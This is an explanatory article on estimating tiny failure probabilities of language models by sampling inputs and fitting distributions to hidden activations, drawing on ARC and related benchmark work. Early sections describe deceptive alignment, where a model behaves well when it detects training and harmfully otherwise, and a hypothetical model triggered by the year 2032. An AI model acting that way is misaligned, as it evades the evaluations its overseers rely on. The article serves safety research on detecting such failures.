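# Estimating very small failure probabilities of language models by sampling hidden activations

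## What a rare failure of a language model is, and how its probability is defined

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and scores every fragment that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run the model repeatedly, adding one fragment at a time until an answer is complete. Most answers are harmless, but on rare occasions a model may produce something its developers never want to see, such as working instructions for a weapon or a command that wipes a customer's files. Developers look for these failures by running the model on many test inputs and counting how often it fails. Counting works well for a failure that occurs once in a hundred inputs. If a failure occurs once in a hundred million, a test of practical size will almost certainly find none, just as it would if the failure were a thousand times rarer or impossible.

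Low-probability estimation means estimating the probability of such a rare failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) stated the problem for language models and introduced a small benchmark with known answers. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works mostly on the theory of AI safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a different kind of estimator.

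### Why one in a billion can matter

Whether a failure rate of one in a billion is negligible depends on how often the model is used. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of $N$ messages, the expected number of failures is $Np$. With $N$ at 2.5 billion, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 expected failures a day, and a rate of one in a billion means 2.5. Even at the lower rate, the chance of a day without any failure is only $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, if messages fail independently. The number of daily messages has probably grown since then. The United Nations University reported 700 million weekly users for July 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion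 users.

This calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but $p can change. A failure rate is the share of traffic made up of failing inputs, so it can rise a thousandfold without any change to the model if people begin to send different text. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this line of work, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hardly any inputs written in 2025 would trigger the failure, but nearly all of those written in 2032 might.

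Adversaries deliberately change the distribution of inputs. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that adversaries may put more resources into searching for failures than the developer's own red team, the testers whose job is to provoke them. A low failure rate on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe from adversaries, because it measures how much of the traffic fails, not how hard a failing input is to find. One can still treat an adversary's search as a random process that produces inputs, and estimate its chance of success even though it has not yet succeeded.

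The Alignment Research Center is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of being in training and harmfully when it does not. Wu and Hilton propose defining a distribution of inputs that gives at least a small probability to anything the model might meet in deployment, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on that distribution. The Alignment Research Center argues that the estimate need not be accurate. A deceptive model will sometimes misclassify its situation, whereas a harmless model will hardly ever do something as complicated as a catastrophe by accident, so an estimator only has to distinguish the two rates. This requires an automatic test that detects real catastrophes and that a useful, harmless model almost never triggers. The Alignment Research Center says it does not yet know how to build one.

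### The formal problem

Stated exactly, the quantity to estimate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,].$$

Here $M$ is the model, a function that turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$. $D$ is the input distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input, and $x \sim D$ means $x$ is drawn at random from $D$. $C$ is a test that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not. Throughout, $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is an estimate of it.

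In the Alignment Research Center's running example, $M$ is an AI assistant for engineers, $x$ is a project description, $M(x)$ is the action the assistant suggests, and $C$ is a "catastrophe detector" that returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. A model's failure probability $p$ is defined only for a particular test $C$ and a particular distribution of inputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* allows $D$ to be anything that one can formally specify, including the output of another generative model, and $C$ to be any yes-or-no property that a computer can evaluate. Wu and Hilton show how to include even a loosely defined property such as "the model writes buggy code". One can pass the output to GPT-4, ask whether the code contains bugs, and set $C$ to 1 if the reply ends in YES. $p$ then measures how often GPT-4 reports a bug, which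 only approximates how often there is one.

### Random inputs and random outputs

In the formula above, chance enters only through the choice of $x$. Once the input is fixed, so is the output. That matches a model under argmax decoding (also called sampling at temperature 0), where the next fragment is always the one with the highest score. Chatbots usually work differently. They draw the next fragment at random, favouring those with higher scores, so that the same prompt gives different answers on different occasions. One can then hold the prompt $x_0$ fixed and ask how often repeated answers $y$ are harmful:

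$$\Pr_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x_0)}\,[\,C(y) = 1\,].$$

Angell, Singhal and colleagues study this second quantity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They object that safety evaluations focus on which inputs lead to harm and leave out the randomness of the model's output.

The two probabilities can be very different. If a model gives a harmful word a probability of one in ten million on some prompt, random sampling will eventually produce the word if the prompt is repeated often enough, but argmax decoding never will, because another word always scores higher. If the harmful word instead scores slightly higher than any other, argmax decoding produces it every time, while random sampling may produce it on only a third of the attempts. In deployment, users send varied prompts and the model samples its replies, so both the input and the decoding are random. The formula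 for $p$ can cover that case too if $x$ includes the random numbers that drive the sampling. Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, study random inputs with argmax decoding. Text generated over more than one step requires different methods.

### From text to activation to token

Following one input through a transformer, the kind of model Wu and Hilton used, shows where else one could look for the rare event. Suppose the input is a string of hexadecimal characters beginning "aa5acbf6". The software first cuts the string into tokens, which are fragments of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary of 48,262 entries. The model replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers and passes these vectors through its layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and a small network then transforms each vector separately.

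After the last layer, the vector at the final position carries all the information that the model will use to predict what comes next. This vector is the activation, $a = f(x)$, where $f$ stands for everything the model has done so far. Two operations remain. LayerNorm recentres and rescales the 512 numbers so that their average and spread are standard. Multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has 512 rows and 48,262 columns, then gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

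$$z(a) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(a)\,W_U .$$

Under argmax decoding the token with the highest logit is the output.

Now pick one token $t$ and let the rare event be that $t$ comes out on top. The margin of this target token is its logit minus the highest logit among all the others:

$$m_t(a) = z_t(a) - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(a).$$

If the target's logit is 9.1 and its best rival's is 11.4, the margin is −2.3 and the rival is the output. The target wins when the margin is above zero. The set of all activations for which this holds is the acceptance region, $S_t$. The same probability therefore has two descriptions:

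$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,M(x) = t\,] = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) \in S_t\,].$$

The probability that an input drawn from the distribution leads to token $t$ exactly equals the probability that the input's activation lands in a certain region of a 512-dimensional space.

A search over activations can take small steps in any direction, which a search over text cannot do because text is discrete. Testing whether an activation lies in the acceptance region also takes only the model's last two operations, while testing a new text means running the whole model. The drawback is that the distribution of activations is known only from examples, obtained by drawing inputs, running the model and recording the vectors, whereas the probability of any input under $D$ can be computed from a formula. Estimating how often activations fall in a region with no recorded vectors therefore requires an assumption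 about the shape of their distribution, and that assumption may assign probability to vectors that no text produces.

Wu and Hilton use the activation vector after LayerNorm. The acceptance region has a simple form there, because the condition that the target scores higher than token $i$ is a linear inequality, and the region is the set of points that satisfy all 48,261 of these inequalities. Parulekar and Liu use the vector before LayerNorm, so they can change it without enforcing the constraints that LayerNorm's output always obeys.

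### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton ran their tests on three transformers with one, two and four layers. All three have activations of width 512, share a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and were trained on web text and Python code. Wu and Hilton chose models that are tiny by commercial standards because finding the true probability of a failure requires running the model billions of times.

The inputs come from eight distributions. Within each distribution, every input has the same number of tokens and each token is drawn independently, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

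| Name | Length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | capitalised word pieces, as in Python names |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, with a colon at the end |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, with "if" at the start |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish word pieces |
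| icl | 29 | a pattern of the form "A for …, R for …", with random words in the gaps |

The string already mentioned is a typical input from hex. One from english begins "ating. is invent School not found from cm". The words occur about as often as they do in English, but they don't form a sentence because each is drawn independently of its neighbours. This independence makes the mathematics tractable, and some of the estimators depend on it, but it also makes the inputs less like the prompts that people write. To avoid tuning their estimators to the test distributions, Wu and Hilton developed them on the first four distributions and fixed them before trying the last four. Parulekar and Liu did the same.

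Wu and Hilton measured the reference probabilities by running each pairing of model and distribution on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counting how often each token was the model's top output. This took roughly a hundred billion runs over the 24 pairings. For each pairing, they then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. With hex inputs, the two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens (159 for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer one), so they used all of them. The benchmark has 5,926 targets in total, each with a reference probability to compare estimates against. The smallest reference probabilities are noisy, because a token with $p = 10^{-9}$ is the top output only about four times in $2^{32}$ runs.

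The target tokens are ordinary vocabulary entries, and outputting one does no harm. As Wu and Hilton say, a developer worried about one particular token could just filter it out. The failures that people worry about unfold over long stretches of generated text, or over a series of actions in which a model forms a plan and carries it out. The benchmark uses a single token instead because the event is then exactly defined. No judge has to decide whether it happened, and each case takes only one run of the model to check, which makes billions of reference runs feasible. Good performance on the benchmark is evidence that a method can estimate small probabilities in this setting, but neither group has tested whether it can do so for a harmful plan.

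Each estimator is limited to about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, far less computation than the reference runs used. With that many direct samples, the expected number of times the model outputs the target is about 0.66 when $p = 10^{-5}$ and about 0.00007 when $p = 10^{-9}$.

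## Why sampling and searching over text return zero

In direct sampling, each input that triggers the target counts as a hit. The number of hits $K$ among $n$ independent inputs has a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. The estimate is $\hat p = K/n$, and dividing its standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat p)}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

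Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 expected hits, which means $n = 100/p$ samples. The chance of no hits at all is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. For the benchmark's budget of 65,536 model calls, these formulas give:

| $p$ | Expected hits | Chance of no hits | Standard deviation of $\hat p$, as a multiple of $p$ | Samples needed for a 10% error |
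|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.66 | 52% | 1.2 | $10^{7}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.066 | 94% | 3.9 | $10^{8}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 12 | $10^{9}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00066 | 99.93% | 39 | $10^{10}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.000066 | 99.993% | 124 | $10^{11}$ |

The $10^{11}$ samples in the last row are about 1.5 million times the budget and 23 times the number Wu and Hilton used to estimate the reference probabilities for each pairing of model and distribution. Parulekar and Liu calculate that these reference probabilities have a relative error of about 48% at $p = 10^{-9}$, 15% at $10^{-8}$ and 4.8% at $10^{-7}$.

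Direct sampling is unbiased, meaning that the average of $\hat p$ over many repetitions equals $p$, but for very rare events no single estimate is close to $p$. With 65,536 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate comes from a single hit and is $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is higher than every probability on the benchmark. If $p = 10^{-9}$, about one repetition in 15,000 gets a hit and returns an estimate 15,000 times too high, and the rest return zero.

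A run of $n$ samples with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability $p$. The chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives $p \approx \ln(20)/n \approx 3/n$, so $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 65,536 samples the bound is $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, which would still allow more than 110,000 failures a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. Lowering the bound to $10^{-9}$ takes three billion samples without a failure. The samples don't show how far below the bound $p$ lies. In his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) notes that one cannot tell from a sample mean of zero whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

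### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more hits out of the same number of runs by drawing inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the event is more common. It then corrects for the switch. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the proposal. Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ gives

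$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\,\big],$$

where $w(x) = D(x)/Q(x)$ is the weight of the input. To estimate $p$, one draws $n$ inputs from $Q$, adds up the weights of those that trigger the target, and divides by $n$. If the proposal makes an input a thousand times more common, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The identity holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every triggering input, so the choice of $Q$ affects only the variance. It can affect the variance enormously.

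Suppose the inputs are six-digit codes, all equally likely, and the model outputs the target only when the first five digits are all 7. Ten codes in a million qualify, so $p = 10^{-5}$, and a thousand direct samples will contain a hit only about once in a hundred attempts. Suppose we instead sample from a proposal in which each of the first five digits is 7 with probability one half, and otherwise one of the other nine digits at random. A hit then has probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so a thousand draws contain about 31 hits on average. Each hit has weight $(0.1/0.5)^5 = 0.00032$, so the expected estimate is $31.25 \times 0.00032 / 1000 = 10^{-5}$, which equals $p$. The relative error is about 18%, and direct sampling would need about 3.2 million samples to match it.

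Now suppose that codes beginning 22222 also trigger the target, while the proposal stays the same. The true probability doubles to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but the proposal produces five leading 2s only once in 1.9 million draws. Almost every run of a thousand draws will therefore contain about 31 codes beginning with five 7s and no codes beginning with five 2s, giving an estimate near $10^{-5}$, half the right answer. The omission can't be detected from such a run, because the hits all have the same weight and the error calculated from their number is still 18%. About one run in 1,900 does include a code with five leading 2s. Its weight of $1.8^5 \approx 19$ raises the estimate to 0.019, more than 900 times too high. Including these rare runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 22 times $p$, compared with 7 times $p$ for direct sampling with the same number of draws.

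Hilton described this trade-off in his talk. The ideal proposal raises the probability of all triggering inputs evenly, while one that concentrates on a tiny subset of them produces huge weights, which add variance. If the proposal were $D$ restricted to the triggering inputs, every weight would equal $p$, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But building that proposal would require already knowing which inputs trigger the event and their total probability.

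### ITGIS: reweighting each position separately

Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to look for a good proposal. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as each input number changes. To apply this to tokens, one represents the token at each position as a list of 48,262 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks which token it is, and takes the gradient of the target's logit $z_t$ with respect to every entry. The value for position $i$ and token $v$ approximates how much the logit would change if $v$ were at position $i$, up to a constant that is the same for every $v$. One backward pass gives these scores for all tokens at all positions, about 1.6 million for a 33-token input, whereas testing the replacements directly would take a separate run for each.

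Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the scores to adjust the token probabilities at each position separately. If $D_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the proposal is

$$Q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\,\exp\!\big(s_i(v)/T\big),$$

where $s_i(v)$ is the gradient score of $v$ at position $i$, averaged over inputs drawn from $Q$. This exponential form is a Boltzmann distribution, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the scores count. At $T = 1$, a token that scores 2 points more than another gains a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ over it. At $T = 0.5$ the factor is 55. A very high $T$ leaves $D$ almost unchanged, and a very low $T$ puts nearly all the probability at each position on one token. This temperature is unrelated to the decoding temperature, which stays at 0. Wu and Hilton tuned it for their benchmark, and Parulekar and Liu reused their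 values.

The definition is circular, since the scores are averages over $Q$ and $Q$ depends on the scores. ITGIS gets around this by refining both repeatedly, a procedure that Wu sets out in pseudocode:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that the first proposal is just $D$.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal and run the model on them.
3. Add up the weights of the inputs that trigger the target and divide by the batch size. This gives one estimate of $p$. The weight of an input is the product of $D_i(x_i)/Q_i(x_i)$ over all its positions.
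4. Average the gradients over the batch and blend the result into the running scores, with recent batches counting most.
5. Compute a new proposal from the updated scores and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the average of the batch estimates. ITGIS fixes each proposal before drawing the batch that uses it, so every batch estimate is unbiased, and so is their average.

How well this works depends on how accurate the scores are. They use the gradient, which describes the effect of a very small change, to estimate what happens when a whole token is replaced. The method in effect takes the change from mixing in 1% of the new token and multiplies it by 100. Attention and the other nonlinear parts of a transformer may not respond in proportion, so a token with a promising score may do little once it is substituted.

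The scores also measure the target's logit rather than its margin over the best rival. Suppose the target's logit is 9.1 and its best rival's is 11.4. A swap that raises the target to 11 gets a high score, but if it also raises the rival to 14, the target trails by 3 instead of 2.3. The weights correct for such misdirected draws on average, but those draws produce no hits.

A more basic limitation is that ITGIS treats the positions as independent. For example, a model might output the target when ten positions all contain "red" or all contain "blue", but never when the colours are mixed. If the proposal gives each colour a probability of one half, all ten positions match only about once in 500 draws. A proposal that favours red often draws all-red inputs but almost never all-blue ones, which is the same problem as with the 22222 codes. No setting of the separate token probabilities avoids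 both problems. The gradient scores can also be misleading, because "blue" at one position makes the target more likely when the other positions are blue and less likely when they are red, so an average over both kinds of input may show no effect.

Long inputs also make unstable weights more likely, because the weight is a product over token positions. If the proposal changes the token's probability by a factor of 1.5 at each of 33 positions, all in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 650,000.

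### MHIS: a random walk through inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) drops the independence between positions by scoring the whole input at once. Wu and Hilton define its proposal as

$$Q(x) = \frac{D(x)\,\exp\!\big(z_t(x)/T\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\exp\!\big(z_t(x)/T\big)\big].$$

This distribution uses the actual logit of the complete input instead of the sum of gradient scores, so an all-red input and an all-blue input can both have high probability while mixtures of the two have low probability. It is hard to sample from because there are more than $10^{154}$ strings of 33 tokens, too many to list when computing $Z$, the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

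MHIS instead takes a random walk that has $Q$ as its long-run distribution, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). From the current input $x$, it chooses a position at random and computes the gradient of the target's logit there. It draws a replacement token from a Boltzmann distribution that favours tokens with high gradient scores, which gives a candidate input $x'$. Hilton explained that this step comes from greedy coordinate gradient, a published method for optimising jailbreak prompts. If $\varphi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the walk moves to $x'$ with probability

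$$\min\!\left\{1,\; \frac{Q(x')\,\varphi(x \mid x')}{Q(x)\,\varphi(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. $Z$ appears in both $Q(x')$ and $Q(x)$, so it cancels.

Suppose $T = 1$ and a replacement token is half as common as the old one under $D$ but raises the target's logit by 1.5. The new input is then $0.5 \times e^{1.5} \approx 2.24$ times as probable under $Q$. If the walk is four times as likely to propose this swap as to propose its reverse, it accepts with probability $2.24/4 = 0.56$. The acceptance step also corrects for errors in the linear approximation that limits ITGIS, because it uses the new input's true logit. Errors in the gradient's estimate lead to rejections and a slower walk, but the long-run distribution remains correct.

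The normalising constant comes back when one turns the walk's hits into an estimate of $p$, because the weight of an input is now

$$w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)} = Z\,\exp\!\big(-z_t(x)/T\big).$$

One can estimate $Z$ from direct samples using its definition, or from the walk itself, since the average of $\exp(-z_t(x)/T)$ under $Q$ is $1/Z$. The second route gives $p$ as a ratio of two averages over the same walk:

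$$p = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\exp(-z_t(x)/T)\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\exp(-z_t(x)/T)\big]} .$$

A ratio of sample averages is slightly biased in a finite run, though the bias shrinks as the walk gets longer.

An idealised case shows how much MHIS can gain. Suppose the target's logit is normally distributed over inputs drawn from $D$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model outputs the target whenever this logit is at least five standard deviations above its mean. Then $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and 65,536 direct samples would contain about 0.02 hits on average. The proposal shifts the logit distribution up by $\sigma/T$ standard deviations. A shift of two standard deviations raises the probability of the event to 0.13%, so 65,536 independent draws from the proposal would contain almost 90 hits on average.

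A larger shift would produce more hits but make $Z$ harder to estimate. With either method of estimating $Z$, the average used has a relative variance of $e^{(\sigma/T)^2} - 1$ per independent sample. Reducing the error in $Z$ to 10% takes about 5,400 independent samples at a shift of two standard deviations and about 810,000 at a shift of three.

The samples from a walk are not independent, either. Each input differs from the one before it by at most one token, so a thousand consecutive steps may contain little more information than a few independent draws. The walk can also get stuck. To go from ten reds to ten blues by single swaps, it has to pass through mixed inputs. If the logit of those inputs is 8 points lower and $T = 1$, each is about 3,000 times less probable than an all-red one (when both colours are equally common under $D$). A walk that starts among the all-red inputs may therefore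 never reach the all-blue ones during the run. MCMC practitioners call this slow mixing. The walk is guaranteed to sample from $Q$ only in the long run, and a limit of 65,536 model calls may be far too low for that.

ITGIS and MHIS both depend on how probable an input is under $D$, and Parulekar and Liu count this dependence among the weaknesses of importance sampling over text. On the benchmark, the probability of an input is the product of its token probabilities. For the prompts that people send to a chatbot, there is no formula for $D(x)$, only a collection of examples. If $D$ is the output of another language model, one can compute $D(x)$ by running that model, but the tokens are then not independent, and ITGIS requires independence. MHIS needs only the ratio $D(x')/D(x)$, which is easier to get, but changing one token changes the probability of every token after it, so each proposed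 swap would require another run of the generating model.

### Where the zeros come from

An importance-sampling estimate is a sum of weights over the hits, so it is exactly zero when there are no hits. If $p_Q$ is the probability of the event under the proposal, the chance that $n$ independent draws contain no hit is $(1 - p_Q)^n$, the same formula as for direct sampling with $p_Q$ in place of $p$. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and 65,536 draws, the proposal has to make the event about 15,000 times more common for the expected number of hits to reach one, and about 46,000 times more common for a 95% chance of at least one hit. ITGIS and MHIS both fall short of this for many of the rarest targets on the benchmark, where Parulekar and Liu found that estimates from both methods frequently collapse to zero.

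A zero from importance sampling is also weaker evidence than a zero from direct sampling. After $n$ independent draws without a hit, one can conclude that $p_Q$ is probably below $3/n$, but $p_Q$ may be smaller than $p$. In the six-digit code example, if only codes beginning 22222 triggered the target, the proposal that favours 7s would make the event 19 times rarer than it is under $D$. Many draws could then produce no hit even though the failure is more common than $3/n$. The gradients are supposed to prevent this by pointing towards triggering inputs, but one cannot tell from a run without a hit whether they did.

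Either method returns an estimate above zero only if it has found at least one explicit input that makes the model fail, which is what a red team looks for. Estimating a probability this way is therefore at least as hard as finding an adversarial input. It is usually harder, because a red team can stop at the first failure, while the estimator has to cover the different kinds of failing input in roughly the right proportions. Wu also writes that importance sampling essentially recovers adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train on them. An estimator that relies on the same kind of search will tend to miss the same failures, which is a problem if the aim is to catch them.

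Searching over text can fail, as in Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032. A tester has to write an input that triggers this detection. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model could detect that other details do not fit. Cryptographic hash functions provide cases where finding the input is hard for any search.

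An unbiased method can still be useful when it returns zero for most targets. With 256 target tokens, each with $p = 10^{-6}$, and one set of 65,536 direct samples, about 94% of the individual estimates will be zero. But the expected number of hits across all 256 targets is almost 17, and the sum of the estimates has a relative error of about 24%. That sum estimates the probability that the model outputs any of the 256 tokens, which is $2.56 \times 10^{-4}$, easily large enough to estimate by direct sampling. The same reasoning applies to importance sampling with a separate proposal for each target. Estimates that are individually very poor may therefore help a developer estimate the total rate of many kinds of failure, or learn whether one model fails more often than another overall.

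Hilton likewise thinks that methods that search for inputs could be useful, though he does not expect them to work in the worst case. He reported that ITGIS and MHIS did better than the activation-based methods in the original experiments.

The benefit of averaging depends on how many of the targets the search reaches. If hits are rare, the average can be correct only if a few runs return enormous overestimates. In the example where codes beginning with 2s made up half of the triggering inputs, only about one run in 1,900 would include them. The others would consistently return half the true value. A developer concerned with one particular failure has no other targets to average over, and a zero could mean either that the failure is impossible or that the search looked in the wrong place.

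## Extrapolating from a distribution fitted to activations

For some models, no practical search can find an input that causes a failure, yet the failure probability is easy to estimate. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 random-looking bits, and no known method finds an input with a given output much faster than guessing. Suppose a model computes the SHA-256 hash of its prompt and misbehaves when the first 30 bits are all zero. Finding one such prompt takes about a billion guesses, and gradients don't help, because changing a single character scrambles the whole hash. But anyone who knows what the model computes can estimate its failure rate as $2^{-30}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, without running it. If all 256 bits have to be zero, the estimate is $2^{-256}$ (about $10^{-77}$), and no practical search would find an example. Wu and Hilton use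 hashing to argue that importance sampling has a limit that other estimators need not share.

### The presumption of independence

The figure of $2^{-256}$ does not come from a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, derive it by following random input bits through the hash function and treating the inputs to each operation as independent. Nearly every intermediate value then comes out uniformly random, so each output bit is zero half the time. Treating the 256 output bits as independent of one another gives $(1/2)^{256}$. The only step that isn't a valid deduction is the presumption of independence: if one knows nothing about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, one takes

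$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

as a default, and revises it if a connection turns up.

The result is a best guess at a fixed but unknown number. The true probability is the number of 256-bit inputs that hash to all zeros, divided by $2^{256}$. The same reasoning gives a chance of $1/e$, or 37%, that there are no such inputs and the true probability is zero.

Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes that differ by 2. Known corrections raise this by about 30%, mostly because $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is. The same argument gives the same estimate for primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues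 point out that the probabilities in these arguments account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection.

When an estimate multiplies many factors, ignoring a dependence between them can cause a very large error. Wu gives the example of counting completed Sudoku grids. There are $9^{81}$ ways to fill the grid with digits, and a random row, column or box contains every digit once with probability $9!/9^9$, about 0.0009. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ valid grids, but the true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$. Accounting exactly for the nine boxes only raises the estimate to about 15,000.

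The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes how the presumption of independence might apply to a neural network. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if its representation is too large in 20 directions at once, and suppose each direction has its own feature in the model that is active on one input in a hundred. Assuming independence, the probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which can be calculated without finding a catastrophic input. But if a single topic in the prompt activates all 20 features together, the true probability is one in a hundred, even though each feature is active just as often as before.

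The analogy with hashing becomes weak here. The designers of SHA-256 worked to remove any usable relationship between its parts, whereas training builds relationships into a language model because they help it predict text. The hashing example shows that one can sometimes estimate a probability without finding an example, but it gives little reason to expect independence among a trained model's activations. There is also no general procedure for deciding when to drop the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator of this kind should have, and know of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

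### Fitting a curve to the margin

Activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton's alternative to searching over text, fits a distribution to activations or logits recorded on random inputs. It then calculates the probability of the event under that distribution, even if no recorded input triggered the event.

Their simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, uses only the margin. It fits a normal distribution to the recorded margins and reads off the probability of a margin above zero. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero lies six standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about $10^{-9}$. (Wu and Hilton actually use a formula based on the height of the normal curve, which behaves almost the same way far from the mean.)

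The largest of 65,536 draws from a normal distribution is typically a little over four standard deviations above the mean. The estimate therefore relies on the fitted curve in a range with no data, where small errors in the fit cause large errors in the estimate. If the standard deviation is 2.2 instead of 2, the estimate rises 25-fold. If the real distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, the estimate may be too low by a much larger factor. Wu and Hilton included this method as a baseline.

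### The acceptance region and whitening

Reducing each activation to a single margin discards most of what the model's last layer reveals. Let $v$ be the activation after LayerNorm and $w_i$ the column of the unembedding matrix that gives token $i$ its logit. The target $t$ beats token $i$ when

$$v \cdot (w_t - w_i) > 0 .$$

The points that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The acceptance region is the intersection of the half-spaces for all the rivals. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and three tokens, the target's column is $(2,1)$, and its rivals' columns are $(0,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. The target then wins where $2v_1 > v_2$ and $v_1 + 2v_2 > 0$, which is a wedge with its point at the origin.

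An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The activations of triggering texts therefore all lie in one connected region, even if the texts themselves form scattered groups that a random walk can't cross between, like the all-red and all-blue inputs on which MHIS failed.

Whether an activation far from the average is unusual depends on the direction. Whitening changes coordinates so that the activations have mean zero, unit variance in every direction, and no correlation. Suppose they have two coordinates, with standard deviations 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.6. On average, the second coordinate then rises by 0.3 for every unit of the first, and what remains after subtracting this trend has a standard deviation of 0.8. With means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, one choice of whitened coordinates is

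$$u_1 = \frac{v_1 - \mu_1}{2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{(v_2 - \mu_2) - 0.3\,(v_1 - \mu_1)}{0.8}.$$

Two activations that differ from the mean by $(4, 1.2)$ and $(4, -1.2)$ are equally far from it in the original coordinates. After whitening, they become $(2, 0)$ and $(2, -3)$, at distances of 2 and 3.6. The second is farther out because its offsets have opposite signs, while the coordinates are positively correlated. Under a normal distribution, it is about 90 times less probable than the first.

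Whitening is a linear map plus a shift, so the half-spaces remain half-spaces. If the map back to the original coordinates is $v = \mu + Au$, then token $t$ beats token $i$ exactly when $g_i \cdot u > c_i$, where $g_i = A^{\top}(w_t - w_i)$ and $c_i = -\mu \cdot (w_t - w_i)$.

### The shortest accepting vector

In whitened coordinates the average activation is at the origin, which lies outside the acceptance region for a rare token. The region's closest point to the origin, $u^*$, is the shortest vector for which the model outputs the target (or the target ties with another token, since $u^*$ is on the boundary). If the activations were normally distributed, their density would fall with distance from the origin as $e^{-\lVert u\rVert^2/2}$, so $u^*$ would also be the most probable accepting activation.

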